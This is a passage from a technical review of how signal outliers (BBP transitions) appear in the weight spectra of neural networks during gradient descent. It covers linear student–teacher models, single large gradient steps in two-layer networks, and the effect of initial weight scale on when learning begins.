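| 5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 | 17.6 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.11 | 14.3 |
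| 8 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 6.1 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

When the signal emerges, it is only about half as strong as the teacher, and the bulk has shrunk by almost half. The overlap then rises from zero at step 5 to 0.65 at step 8.

The largest singular value is a less useful indicator of the transition. It falls with the bulk until the threshold, then more slowly until around step 10, and then climbs towards 1. Lauditi and colleagues define the "BBP time" as the first moment at which an outlier leaves the bulk, and describe it as the point where the weight updates detectably change the largest singular value. In this model that change is a gap opening above the bulk, so someone who waited for the largest singular value to rise would date the transition several steps too late.

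### The critical size of a single step

Setting $t = 1$ turns the same inequality into a condition on the step size. The equivalent strength of one step is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, and it reaches $\sigma r^{1/4}$ at

$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{1 + 1/(r^{1/4}\sigma)} .$$

For $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the critical step is 0.457. A student that takes one larger step has an outlier immediately, while a student that takes smaller steps needs several. The critical step is smaller when the matrix has more inputs per output. With 100 inputs per output, $r$ is 0.01 and the critical step is 0.24.

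The critical step size falls during training. After $t$ steps it is $1-(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)^{-1/t}$, or 0.024 at $t = 25$ for the same $r$ and $\sigma$. Park, Bocchi and colleagues plot this as a surface in step size, initial scale and time, and call crossing the surface at a fixed step size a dynamical BBP transition.

They checked the one-step predictions on random matrices with $N = 100$ and $D = 200$, using a teacher built from two Gaussian vectors, each scaled to unit length. Starting from weights with $\sigma = 1$, they took a single gradient step of varying size and recorded the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$, the square of the top singular value of $W$. This eigenvalue followed the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk for $\eta$ below 0.457 and the outlier formula for larger steps. The overlap with $u$ stayed small up to the critical step, then climbed to 1 at $\eta = 1$. The formula gives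 $q^2 = 0.33$ for a step of 0.5, 0.74 for 0.6, and 0.94 for 0.75. At $\eta = 1$ the noise term vanishes, so one step copies the teacher exactly.

In a 100 × 200 matrix the threshold is blurred, but only over a small range of training steps. For a single step, the critical window covers step sizes from 0.41 to 0.49. At $\eta = 0.1$ it covers steps 5.0 to 6.4, and at $\eta = 0.01$, steps 53 to 67. When Park, Bocchi and colleagues rescaled the step-size axis of their Binder cumulant curves by a power of $N$, the curves for all four matrix sizes coincided, as expected if a single sharp transition underlies the gradual ones seen at finite size.

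### The phase diagram and where its names come from

Park, Bocchi and colleagues summarise the one-step results in a diagram with the step size on one axis and $1/\sigma$ on the other. They name the regions after magnetic phases. In a ferromagnet, atomic spins align. In a paramagnet, heat keeps their directions random. In a disordered magnet, or spin glass, random couplings between the spins freeze them in irregular directions.

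Three of the same researchers had introduced this analogy in 2025. Park and colleagues treated the outputs of the last hidden layer as "soft spins", the spread of the initial weights as disorder, and the step size divided by the batch size as temperature, because small batches make the updates noisier. Physicists studying spin glasses usually vary the average coupling divided by its spread. In a network, the couplings between soft spins are products of output weights, so their average and spread are both proportional to $\sigma^2$, and the ratio does not depend on $\sigma$. So Park and colleagues plotted $1/\sigma$ instead, and found in experiments that it separated the phases well.

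Those experiments used a student with three inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and tanh activations. Only the matrix between the two hidden layers was trained, and the rest was copied from the teacher. For each setting of step size and $\sigma$, 100 students were trained for 100,000 steps. The average final loss ranged from about $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-7}$ and was low only where both temperature and disorder were low, a region called the ferromagnetic phase.

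The linear model keeps the vocabulary but gives it different content. Its boundaries after one step are

$$\eta = 1, \qquad \eta_c^{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \frac{1}{r^{1/4}\sigma}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\eta_c^+$ is the critical step size above. They divide the diagram as follows.

| Region | Step size | After one step | After further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordered | below $\eta_c^+$ | no outlier | outlier appears at $t_c$ |
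| Ferromagnetic | from $\eta_c^+$ to 1 | outlier along the teacher | overlap climbs to 1 |
| Paramagnetic | above 1 | outlier along the teacher | weights oscillate, and diverge if $\eta > 2$ |
| Second disordered region, inside the paramagnetic one | above $\eta_c^-$, if $\sigma > r^{-1/4}$ | no outlier | weights oscillate, and diverge if $\eta > 2$ |

In the 2025 experiments, students in the disordered phase failed to learn. Large initial weights push hyperbolic tangent units to the flat ends of their range, where gradients nearly vanish, and after 100,000 steps the students' hidden features still resembled their random initial ones. A linear student has no such flat regions, so "disordered" here means only that the teacher's signal takes more than one step to appear as an outlier. With $\sigma = 10$ and a step size of $\eta = 0.85$, which is below the critical value of 0.89, the student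 has no outlier after one step but has one after two, by which time its loss has fallen to 0.05% of its initial value.

As $\sigma$ grows, the critical step size approaches 1 and the ferromagnetic region closes. Park, Bocchi and colleagues conclude that no optimal setting exists in this limit. That is hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which a step of exactly 1 reaches the teacher for every $\sigma$. The narrowing region means only that fewer step sizes make the teacher visible after one step.

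### Step sizes above one

When $\eta$ exceeds 1, the factor $1-\eta$ is negative, so each step overshoots the teacher. One step leaves noise of scale $(\eta-1)\sigma$ and a signal of strength $\eta$, and the teacher is visible if $\eta > (\eta-1)\,\sigma r^{1/4}$. If $\sigma r^{1/4}$ is at most 1, every $\eta > 1$ satisfies this condition. If it is above 1, only step sizes below $\eta_c^- = \sigma r^{1/4}/(\sigma r^{1/4}-1)$ do. A very large step multiplies the noise and the teacher by almost the same factor, so the outcome depends on whether a teacher of strength 1 would be visible in noise of scale $\sigma$.

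At $r = 0.5$ the second branch therefore exists only for $\sigma$ above 1.19. The table gives both branches for several initial scales, with the critical time at $\eta = 0.1$ for comparison.

| Initial scale $\sigma$ | $\eta_c^+$ | $\eta_c^-$ | Critical time at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | none | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.46 | none | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2.47 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.42 | 14.0 |
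| 10 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 21.3 |

Park, Bocchi and colleagues connect the second branch to transient transitions, in which an outlier appears and later disappears. Here it appears and disappears as the step size increases, with the number of steps held at one. For a fixed step size below 1, the equivalent strength only grows during training, so an outlier that has appeared never returns to the bulk. For an outlier to disappear over time, the data must be limited or uneven.

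They also report that the overlaps at $\eta > 1$ fade as training continues, and call them spurious. With unlimited data, the formula for $W(t)$ only partly supports this. When $1 < \eta < 2$, the student still converges to the teacher, so the overlap ends at 1, but the outlier can appear and disappear before it becomes permanent. For $\eta = 1.9$, $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the equivalent strengths over the first six steps are 2.11, 0.23, 2.37, 0.52, 2.69 and 0.88, against a threshold of 0.84. The outlier is present after steps 1 and 3, absent after steps 2 and 4, and permanent from step 5.

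Above 2 the weights diverge, approaching an ever larger multiple of $W(0) - W^*$. The overlap then settles at the value for a signal of strength 1 in noise of scale $\sigma$, which is 0.33 for $\sigma = 1$ and zero for $\sigma$ above 1.19. A simulation with finitely many examples can lose the alignment even at small $\sigma$, because the weights diverge fastest along the input direction with the largest sample variance, and this direction is unrelated to the teacher. That may explain the fading in the simulations.

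### Detecting the transition without the teacher

To find the transition when $u$ is unknown, Park, Bocchi and colleagues propose comparing students with one another. They train several on the same task from different random seeds, take the top singular vector of each, and average the absolute cosine between pairs. They call this average the self-overlap.

Its value follows from splitting each student's top vector into a part along $u$ and a remainder:

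$$w^a = q\,u + \sqrt{1-q^2}\;w^a_\perp .$$

Two seeds share $u$, but their remainders are unrelated. If the signs of the vectors agree, their cosine is

$$w^a\!\cdot w^b = q^2 + (1-q^2)\,w^a_\perp\!\cdot w^b_\perp ,$$

and the second term vanishes for large matrices. The self-overlap therefore equals $q^2$, since each of the two vectors contributes one factor of $q$. In simulations across the whole phase diagram, it picked out the same region as the true overlap.

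At finite size, the self-overlap has a higher noise floor. Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.01, but an average absolute cosine of about 0.08. Pure noise therefore gives a self-overlap of about 0.08 at $N = 100$, which makes a modest real overlap harder to distinguish from chance than it would be if the teacher were known.

The measure also assumes that any agreement between seeds comes from the labels. This is safe in the linear model, because the inputs have no preferred direction and the students share only the teacher. Real data do have preferred directions. In an experiment on face photographs, Park, Bocchi and colleagues found that what networks trained with overly large steps had in common was the main directions of variation in the photographs, which they could pick up without learning the labels.

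A second restriction is that the layer determines which singular vectors can be compared between students. In the linear student, the left singular vectors are comparable because each row of the matrix belongs to a particular output. With a hidden layer, two networks can reach the same solution with their hidden units in a different order, so comparing the first layer's left singular vectors is meaningless. Its right singular vectors are still comparable because every network receives the same input coordinates. In deeper layers, neither the rows nor the columns have a fixed order, and Park, Bocchi and colleagues leave that case open.

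### The loss at the critical time

Tracking the loss is the simplest way to test whether $t_c$ is the onset of learning. It is

$$L(t) = \tfrac12 (1-\eta)^{2t}\,\lVert W(0) - W^*\rVert^2 ,$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The curve is a plain exponential that passes through $t_c$ without a bend.

The remaining numbers in this comparison are calculated from the model's formulas with $N = 100$, $D = 200$ and $\sigma = 1$. The student has 20,000 initial weights with variance 1/200, so their squares add up to about 100. The teacher adds 1. The starting loss is half the total, about 50.5, of which the teacher accounts for 0.5. The other 99% comes from the student's random output, so most of the fall in loss during training comes from removing this noise.

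At the critical time, $(1-\eta)^{t}$ equals $1/(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)$, so the loss has fallen to $1/(1+r^{1/4}\sigma)^2$ of its initial value, whatever the step size. For $\sigma = 1$ this is 29%, so 71% of the learning, measured by the fall in loss, happens before any outlier exists. For $\sigma = 10$, 99% does.

An equally strong, opposite objection is that learning, if it means making useful predictions, starts well after the transition. At $t_c$ the loss is 14.9, while a network with all weights at zero would have a loss of 0.5. At $\eta = 0.1$, the student does not do better than the zero network until step 22, long after the outlier has appeared. This delay grows with the size of the matrix, because the initial loss is proportional to $N$ while $t_c$ depends only on $r$, $\sigma$ and $\eta$. With $N = 10{,}000$ and the same shape, the outlier still appears between steps 5 and 6, but the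 student does not beat the zero network until step 44.

The speed at which the loss falls also changes only gradually at the edge of the ferromagnetic region. For $\sigma = 1$, each step leaves 30.3% of the loss at a step size of 0.45, just below the boundary, and 29.2% at 0.46, just above it. A step size of 1.5, well inside the paramagnetic region, reduces the loss exactly as fast as a step size of 0.5.

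### What becomes visible, and to whom

The teacher component of the weights, $u^\top W v$, also grows smoothly, following $1-(1-\eta)^t$ from the first step, apart from a small random offset. Anyone who knew $u$ and $v$ could measure it directly. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $D = 200$, the growth term reaches 0.19 after two steps, more than three times the offset's standard deviation of 0.057, while the top singular vector still points in a random direction. The singular vectors take longer to align with the teacher because the teacher has to stand out from all other possible directions, some of which contain a lot of noise by chance.

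Someone who saved the initial weights and knows the step size can also solve the update rule for the teacher after one step, as $W^* = [W(1) - (1-\eta)W(0)]/\eta$. The teacher can be detectable even earlier, in the first gradient, $W(0) - W^*$, which is a signal of strength 1 in noise of scale $\sigma$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.5$ this signal is above the threshold, so in a large matrix the gradient's top left singular vector already has a squared overlap of 0.33 with $u$. The top left singular vector of the weights does not exceed this overlap until step 7.

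When the initial weights are larger, with $\sigma$ above 1.19, the gradient has no outlier at the first step and never acquires one, because its singular vectors never change. The weights still acquire an outlier at $t_c$.

In this model, the transition marks when the signal becomes detectable from the final weights alone, without the teacher, the gradients or the starting point. This matters in practice when keeping only the top singular component of the student's matrix. At step 6, just past the threshold, this truncated student has a loss of about 0.83, which is worse than predicting zero. Its loss falls to 0.35 at step 8 and 0.19 at step 10, when the full student's loss is still 6.1. Before the threshold, the same truncation keeps a random direction and does no better than the zero network.

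When the teacher has several directions, the times at which outliers appear can also mislead about when the student learns each direction. For a direction of strength $s^*$, the critical time becomes $-\ln(1+r^{1/4}\sigma/s^*)/\ln(1-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, a direction of strength 1 appears at step 5.8 and one of strength 0.2 at step 15.7. The student learns both at the same relative rate from the first step and has 65% of each after ten steps, but a plot of the singular values would make it look as if it learned one and then the other.

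Coeurdoux and colleagues link learning to the outlier, but when they trained a small attention model on a known teacher, one of the weight matrices developed outliers orthogonal to the teacher. An outlier therefore shows that the matrix has acquired some structure, but the overlap is needed to determine whether that structure is the signal.

The shrinking bulk is the feature of this model least likely to carry over to other networks. It shrinks because the student has $N$ outputs, each with its own target, so every random weight causes an error that the gradient corrects. In a network with few outputs, the gradient corrects the random weights much less. Lauditi and colleagues found that in deep linear networks with a fixed number of outputs, the bulk stays where it was while a few outliers grow out of it. If the bulk did not shrink in the one-layer model, the condition for the outlier to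 appear would be $1-(1-\eta)^t > \sigma r^{1/4}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the outlier would appear after 17.4 steps instead of 5.8, and for $\sigma$ above 1.19 a teacher of strength 1 would never become visible.

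## One large gradient step in a two-layer network

The linear model in the previous section has no activation function and has a separate target for each row of its weight matrix. Adding an activation function moves the BBP threshold by a calculable amount. Replacing the separate targets with a second layer and a single output has a larger effect, because the outlier can then represent only part of what the network has to learn.

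### An activation function on each output

Park, Bocchi and colleagues kept one layer with $N$ outputs but passed each output through a nonlinear function $\varphi$, in both teacher and student. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, one step then gives approximately

$$W' = (1-\mu_2\eta)\,W + \mu_1\eta\,W^* .$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average of $\varphi'(h^*)\varphi'(h)$, where $h^*$ and $h$ are a teacher output and a student output before the activation function. It measures how much of the teacher gets through the nonlinearity. The factor $\mu_2$ sets how fast the random weights shrink. The critical step becomes

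$$\eta_c = \left(\mu_2 + \frac{\mu_1}{r^{1/4}\sigma}\right)^{-1},$$

and the noise disappears entirely at $\eta = 1/\mu_2$.

For the rectifier (ReLU), $\mu_1 = 1/4$ because a teacher unit and a student unit are both active on a quarter of the inputs, and $\mu_2 = 1/2$ because a student unit is active on half of them. The result is the same as for a linear student that takes half the step towards a teacher half as strong. With $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the critical step is 1.25, compared with 0.46 in the linear model.

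The hyperbolic tangent flattens out for large inputs, so its factors depend on $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$ they are about 0.61 and 0.18, which gives a critical step of 1.11. At $\sigma = 10$ the critical step rises to about 100. The linear student's critical step is 0.89. In simulations, the boundaries calculated for the first step still separated the phases after 75 steps, although the high-overlap region had spread to smaller step sizes.

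In a two-layer network, the teacher's first-layer weights affect the student's gradient only in proportion to the overlap between the two networks' output layers, which is close to zero at random initialization. If the student's output layer has the same initial scale as its first layer, small initial weights also shrink the gradient. Smaller initial weights therefore require a larger step before an outlier appears, whereas in the linear model they allowed a smaller one. If the student's output layer already matches the teacher's, the phase diagram is close to that of a single layer.

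### Why the first gradient is nearly rank one

The case with a random output layer has an exact solution. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, studied the network

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$. The first-layer weights have $\sigma = 1$, the output weights $a_i$ have variance $1/N$, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The number of examples $n = \alpha D$, the width $N$ and the input dimension $D$ all grow in proportion. The output weights stay fixed while the first layer takes one step, which moves row $i$ by

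$$\eta\,a_i\,\frac1n\sum_{\mu=1}^n \big(y_\mu - f(x_\mu)\big)\,\varphi'(w_i\cdot x_\mu)\,x_\mu .$$

The initial output $f$ is about $1/\sqrt N$ in size, so $y - f$ is almost equal to the label $y$. The factor $\varphi'(w_i \cdot x)$ differs from row to row, but one can show using Hermite polynomials that these differences have little effect.

The first Hermite polynomials are $H_0 = 1$, $H_1 = z$, $H_2 = z^2-1$ and $H_3 = z^3-3z$. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the average of $H_jH_k$ is zero when $j \neq k$ and $k!$ when $j = k$. A function can therefore be split into uncorrelated parts of increasing degree,

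$$\varphi(z) = \sum_k c_k H_k(z), \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{k!}\,\mathbb E[\varphi(z)H_k(z)] .$$

The coefficient $c_1$ is the strength of the linear part. It is 0.5 for the rectifier and about 0.61 for the hyperbolic tangent. Since the derivative of $H_k$ is $kH_{k-1}$,

$$\varphi'(z) = c_1 + 2c_2H_1(z) + 3c_3H_2(z) + \dots$$

The constant $c_1$ contributes $\eta c_1 a_i b$ to row $i$, with

$$b = \frac1n\sum_\mu y_\mu x_\mu .$$

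Every row receives a multiple of the same vector $b$, so the contribution is the rank-one matrix $\eta c_1\,ab^\top$. The next term, proportional to $c_2$, also depends on the row's weights $w_i$. Suppose the target depends on the input only through $z = \beta\cdot x$ for a unit vector $\beta$ (a single-index target), and let $c_k^*$ be its Hermite coefficients. The part of the $c_2$ term that carries information about $\beta$ is $4\eta c_2c_2^*\,a_i(\beta\cdot w_i)\,\beta$. A random row is nearly perpendicular to $\beta$, with $\beta\cdot w_i$ of size $1/\sqrt D$, so this part is smaller than the first term by a factor of order $1/\sqrt D$. Ba and colleagues proved that everything beyond $ab^\top$ is smaller by a factor of about $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

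On average over the data, $b$ equals $c_1^*\beta$, because averaging the product of the label and $x$ keeps only the linear part of the target. The first gradient is therefore approximately the outer product of the student's output weights $a$ and a noisy estimate of the best linear predictor. Its left singular vector points along $a$, which is random and contains no information about the target.

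### When the outlier appears, and what it points at

Both $a$ and $b$ are independent of the initial $W$, so the threshold theorem applies directly. The vector $a$ has length one, and the squared length of $b$ is $c_1^{*2} + \mathbb E[y^2]/\alpha$, where the second term is sampling noise. The signal strength is therefore

$$s = \eta\,c_1\sqrt{c_1^{*2} + \mathbb E[y^2]/\alpha},$$

and an outlier appears when $s > r^{1/4}$. The bulk doesn't shrink as it did in the linear model, because one step at this scale leaves the other singular values where they were.

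The squared overlap between the outlier's right singular vector and $\beta$ is the product of two factors. One is the usual overlap $q_v^2$ with $b$, and the other is the share of $b$'s squared length that lies along $\beta$. For a hyperbolic tangent in both student and target, no label noise and $r = 0.5$, the formulas give:

| Samples per dimension $\alpha$ | Step size at which the outlier appears | Share of $b$ along $\beta$ | Overlap with $\beta$ at $\eta = 4$ |
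|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| unlimited | 2.29 | 1 | 0.61 |

With less data, the outlier appears at a smaller step size because sampling noise makes $b$ longer, but the outlier's direction is mostly random. Noisy labels have the same effect. An early outlier is therefore not evidence that the network has found the target quickly.

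### From the weights to the hidden units

Predictions depend on the weights through the outputs of the hidden units, which most papers call features. An outlier in the weights need not show up there. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, computed the features on fresh data after a few steps of constant size and proved that their spectrum has an outlier only under two conditions. The weights must have one, and

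$$\frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac1N\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\ell-\lambda_i}\right)^2 < 1 ,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the bulk eigenvalues of the features' true covariance and $\ell$ is its outlier. This is a second BBP threshold, caused by observing the features on only $n$ examples.

When an outlier first leaves the bulk of the weights, $\ell$ is at the edge of the bulk and the sum is infinite. Unless data are unlimited, the outlier therefore needs a larger step to appear in the features than in the weights. In the example above, with as many fresh examples as training examples, the required step rises from 1.59 for the weights to 2.16 for the features at $\alpha = 1$, and from 2.03 to 2.32 at $\alpha = 4$. Once the outlier appears in the features, its singular vector aligns with the test labels, as Ba and colleagues had conjectured.

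The same theorem describes what random layers do to structure already in the data, such as clusters. A similar condition holds at each layer, with the hidden units in the role of the samples. If the other eigenvalues are concentrated at 1, a data eigenvalue remains an outlier after a layer only if it exceeds the critical value of Baik and colleagues, which is $1+\sqrt{n/N}$ for $n$ examples and $N$ units. This value is 2 when there are as many units as examples and 1.5 when there are four times as many. When an eigenvalue does remain an outlier, its eigenvector is less well aligned with the clusters than before, and the alignment keeps falling with depth. In simulations with two-cluster data, the alignment fell more slowly with wider layers, and after fifty steps of gradient descent it could increase from layer to layer.

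### A small step helps but stays linear

Ba and colleagues tested whether the step improves predictions by refitting the output weights with ridge regression on a second dataset and comparing the test error with that of a network whose first layer was still random. For an odd activation function and a step size that stays constant as the network grows, the step lowers the error for every $\alpha$ and $r$, even when it is too small to produce an outlier, unless $c_1$, $c_1^*$ or $\eta$ is zero. The improvement shrinks towards zero as the network becomes much wider than the input.

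There is a floor under the error, however. The network cannot do better than the best linear function of the inputs, which leaves an error of at least

$$\sum_{k\ge2}k!\,c_k^{*2}.$$

The floor is about 7% of the label variance for a hyperbolic tangent target and about 27% for a rectifier target. It applies however far the outlier is above the bulk, as long as $\eta$ doesn't grow with $N$.

This is because each hidden unit changes very little. A step of size $\eta$ changes the input to unit $i$ by $\eta c_1a_i(b\cdot x)$, which is of order $\eta/\sqrt N$, and $\varphi$ is nearly linear over such a small range. The outlier is visible because thousands of these small changes lie along the same direction, but no single unit changes enough to make its response noticeably nonlinear along that direction.

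An outlier in the weights is therefore neither sufficient for learning a nonlinear function nor necessary for improving on random features. It does show that the update is large enough to stand out from the noise, and with enough data it also reveals $\beta$.

The proof of the floor covers any fixed number of small steps if the output layer trains on separate data. Simulations matched the theory for the first 50 steps, but Ba and colleagues found that it can fail when the first layer trains for longer.

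### A step that grows with the width

If $\eta$ grows like $\sqrt N$, the input to each unit changes by an amount comparable to its initial size, and the sum of squared entries of the update is comparable to that of $W$. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, $\sqrt N$ is 100, whereas the outlier in the example above appears at a step size of about 2.

After such a step, unit $i$ computes roughly $\varphi(\kappa_i z + \xi_i)$, where $\xi_i$ is the random input it had before and $\kappa_i$ is proportional to $\eta a_i$. Averaging over many units with similar $\kappa$ removes the randomness and leaves a smoothed copy of $\varphi$ along the right direction. Ba and colleagues measured how well the best such copy fits the target:

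$$\tau^* = \inf_\kappa\ \mathbb E_z\Big[\big(\varphi^*(z) - \mathbb E_\xi\,\varphi(\kappa z+\xi)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\varphi^*$ is the target as a function of $z$. They proved that the test error is at most $10\tau^*$ plus terms that vanish as $\alpha$ grows.

If both functions are the error function, smoothing turns $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z+\xi)$ into $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z/\sqrt3)$. Setting $\kappa = \sqrt3$ then reproduces the target exactly, and the error falls to zero in proportion to $1/\alpha$, whereas the best linear model would leave about 9% of the variance unexplained. If both functions are hyperbolic tangents, the fit is imperfect, but the network still has a lower error than the best linear model when $\alpha$ is large enough. The guarantee covers only pairs of functions with a small $\tau^*$, and Ba and colleagues expect that most targets need more than one step.

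### Step sizes in between

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, mapped the range between the two scalings. They expanded the features after the step in powers of the update. On top of the initial features, they found a sum of rank-one terms, in which the term of degree $k$ is

$$c_1^k c_k\,\eta^k\,(\tilde Xb)^{\circ k}\,(a^{\circ k})^\top .$$

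Here $\tilde X$ holds the fresh inputs, and $\circ k$ raises every entry to the power $k$. The first vector has length of order $\sqrt n$. The second has $N$ entries of size $N^{-k/2}$, so its length shrinks like $N^{-(k-1)/2}$. The bulk of the features also has size of order $\sqrt n$. The degree-$k$ term therefore rises above the bulk when $\eta^k$ exceeds $N^{(k-1)/2}$, that is, when $\eta$ grows faster than $n^{(k-1)/(2k)}$.

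A linear outlier thus needs only a constant step size, a quadratic one needs a step size of order $n^{1/4}$, and a cubic one needs order $n^{1/3}$. The thresholds approach $n^{1/2}$ as the degree increases. At each threshold the test error drops suddenly if both the target and the activation function have a component of that degree, and between thresholds it stays level. The hyperbolic tangent has $c_2 = 0$, so it produces no quadratic outlier at any step size in this range.

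All these outliers are in the features. The weight matrix still has only one outlier, along $b$, no matter how many polynomial degrees the network can fit. Counting outliers in the weights would therefore not distinguish a network that is still linear from one that has learned a cubic function.

Moniri and colleagues compared two targets in a simulation with 1,000 examples, 500 hidden units and 300 inputs. One target was linear with label noise, and the other replaced the noise with a quadratic term of the same variance. The two errors fell together while $\eta$ was below about $n^{1/4}$ and separated above it. At this size the predicted thresholds for the quadratic and cubic terms are 5.6 and 10, less than a factor of two apart, so the steps in the error curve are blurred. Moniri and colleagues noted that convergence to the theory can be slow.

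### Targets without a linear part

If $c_1^* = 0$, the average of $b$ is zero, so $b$ is entirely sampling noise. The weights can still acquire an outlier. With a hyperbolic tangent student, labels of variance one, $\alpha = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, it appears at $\eta = 1.39$. But the outlier's direction is random, and Moniri and colleagues showed that in this case the step leaves the loss unchanged in the limit.

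The information exponent $k$ of a target is the lowest degree, not counting the constant, at which its Hermite coefficient is nonzero. It is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 2 for $z^2-1$. The first term of the gradient that carries information about $\beta$ has degree $k$ and contains the factor $(\beta\cdot w_i)^{k-1}$, so its size is about $\eta D^{-(k-1)/2}$. The sampling noise in the gradient is about $\eta\sqrt{D/n}$. A larger step multiplies both by the same factor, so only more data can raise the signal above the noise, which requires $n > D^k$.

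Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved this rate in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*. With fewer than about $D^k$ examples, only a vanishing fraction of each hidden unit's weights lies along the target directions. With $D^k$ examples and a step larger than the $\sqrt N$ scale by a factor of $D^{(k-1)/2}$, every unit acquires a sizeable component along those directions. At $D = 1{,}000$, a quadratic target needs on the order of a million examples. So many examples are needed partly because training takes only one step. Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once needs only about $D^{k-1}$, though it has to process them in sequence.

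Structure in the inputs can also help. In *Learning in the Presence of Low-Dimensional Structure*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2023) study inputs with extra variance $\theta$ along the direction that determines the labels, with the number of examples proportional to $D$. If the target is a polynomial of degree $p$ with information exponent $k$, kernel ridge regression, which uses fixed features, succeeds only when $\theta$ grows at least as fast as $D^{1-1/p}$. For a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, growth faster than $D^{1-1/k}$ is enough. For a quartic polynomial with $k = 2$, these rates are $D^{3/4}$ for the kernel and $D^{1/2}$ for the network.

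A rough estimate suggests where the network's condition comes from. Extra variance multiplies both each unit's chance overlap with the direction and the input in the gradient by $\sqrt\theta$. The signal's strength becomes $\sqrt\theta\,(\theta/D)^{(k-1)/2}$, which exceeds the order-one bulk when $\theta$ is larger than $D^{1-1/k}$.

### Several directions and several steps

When a target depends on more than one direction and $n$ is proportional to $D$, a single step finds only one of them, because $b$ is a single vector. Dandi and colleagues compared the targets $z_1 + z_1z_2$ and $z_1 + z_2z_3$, where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are separate input coordinates. In both cases, one step teaches the first layer only $z_1$, but the test error falls far below that of random features for the first target and barely changes for the second. Once the hidden units respond nonlinearly to $z_1$, the network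 can fit any function of $z_1$ multiplied by a linear function of the other coordinates, which includes $z_1z_2$ but not $z_2z_3$.

The same distinction determines which directions the network can learn in later steps. Dandi and colleagues used a fresh batch of order $D$ examples at every step and held the number of hidden units fixed. A step learns a new direction if the target has a nonzero average slope along it for some fixed values of the input along the directions already learned. In the first target, the average slope along $z_2$ is $z_1$, so the second step learns $z_2$. In the second target, the average slopes along $z_2$ and $z_3$ are zero for every value of $z_1$, so the network doesn't learn these directions in any fixed number of steps.

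A small change to the target can matter a great deal. For both

$$z_1+z_2+z_1^2-z_2^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2,$$

the first step learns $v = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$. Written in terms of $v$ and the perpendicular direction $v_\perp$, the quadratic part is $2vv_\perp$ in the first case and $v^2+v_\perp^2$ in the second. The network learns $v_\perp$ at the second step in the first case and never in the second. An outlier along one true direction therefore says little about whether the others will follow.

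### Training to the end

Some of these limits come from taking a single step, not from the network. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed networks at the minimum of the loss. One of their models has the activation function $z^2$ with its mean subtracted, so $c_1 = 0$ and the rank-one term $ab^\top$ is absent. Its target is purely quadratic. One step would need about $D^2$ examples.

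Training this network with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) is equivalent to estimating a matrix with a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. Defilippis and colleagues gave the target matrix eigenvalues that fall off as $i^{-\gamma}$. With little weight decay and noisy labels, the test error begins to fall once $n$ is much larger than $D$, in proportion to

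$$(n/D)^{-1+1/(2\gamma)} .$$

For $\gamma = 1$, four times as much data halves the error.

If weight decay stays small, adding data eventually increases the error. For $\gamma = 1$, the error starts to rise when $n/D$ is about $D^{4/9}$, where the network begins to fit the label noise, and it peaks when $n$ is close to $D^2$. Stronger weight decay avoids the peak. Defilippis and colleagues split the error into underfitting, overfitting and approximation terms and linked each one to the spectrum of the trained weights. Their formulas rely on a method outside the range where it has been proved, but they matched simulations closely.

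The target's eigenvalues follow a power law, so there is no sharp division between signal and non-signal directions, and the trained spectrum reflects signal strength, label noise and weight decay together. The number of isolated outliers would describe such a network poorly, as Forner and colleagues found for power-law signals in a random matrix.

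## How the size of the initial weights changes the start of learning

In the one-layer linear model, smaller initial weights make the teacher appear sooner as an outlier in the weight spectrum. In a two-layer linear network whose layers both start small, shrinking the weights further does not change when the outlier appears, but it delays the drop in the loss because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights. Whether the outlier appears before the loss falls depends on how far the weights must move to fit the task relative to their initial size. A network can learn its whole task without producing an outlier if that distance is relatively small, while tiny initial weights make the outlier appear long before the loss falls.

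### Learning with no outlier

Consider a student with $N$ linear hidden units and one output,

$$f(x) = \frac1\gamma\,u^\top W x .$$

The random unit vector $u$ holds the output weights and stays fixed, $\gamma$ is a constant chosen before training, and only $W$ trains. The target is $v\cdot x$ for a unit vector $v$, and the data are unlimited. A perfect fit requires $W^\top u = \gamma v$. Gradient descent changes $W$ only along $u$, so it ends at

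$$W_{\text{end}} = W_0 + u\,(\gamma v - W_0^\top u)^\top .$$

The update has rank one and strength $\sqrt{\gamma^2+\sigma^2}$. Its $\gamma v$ part fits the target, and the other part cancels the student's random initial output.

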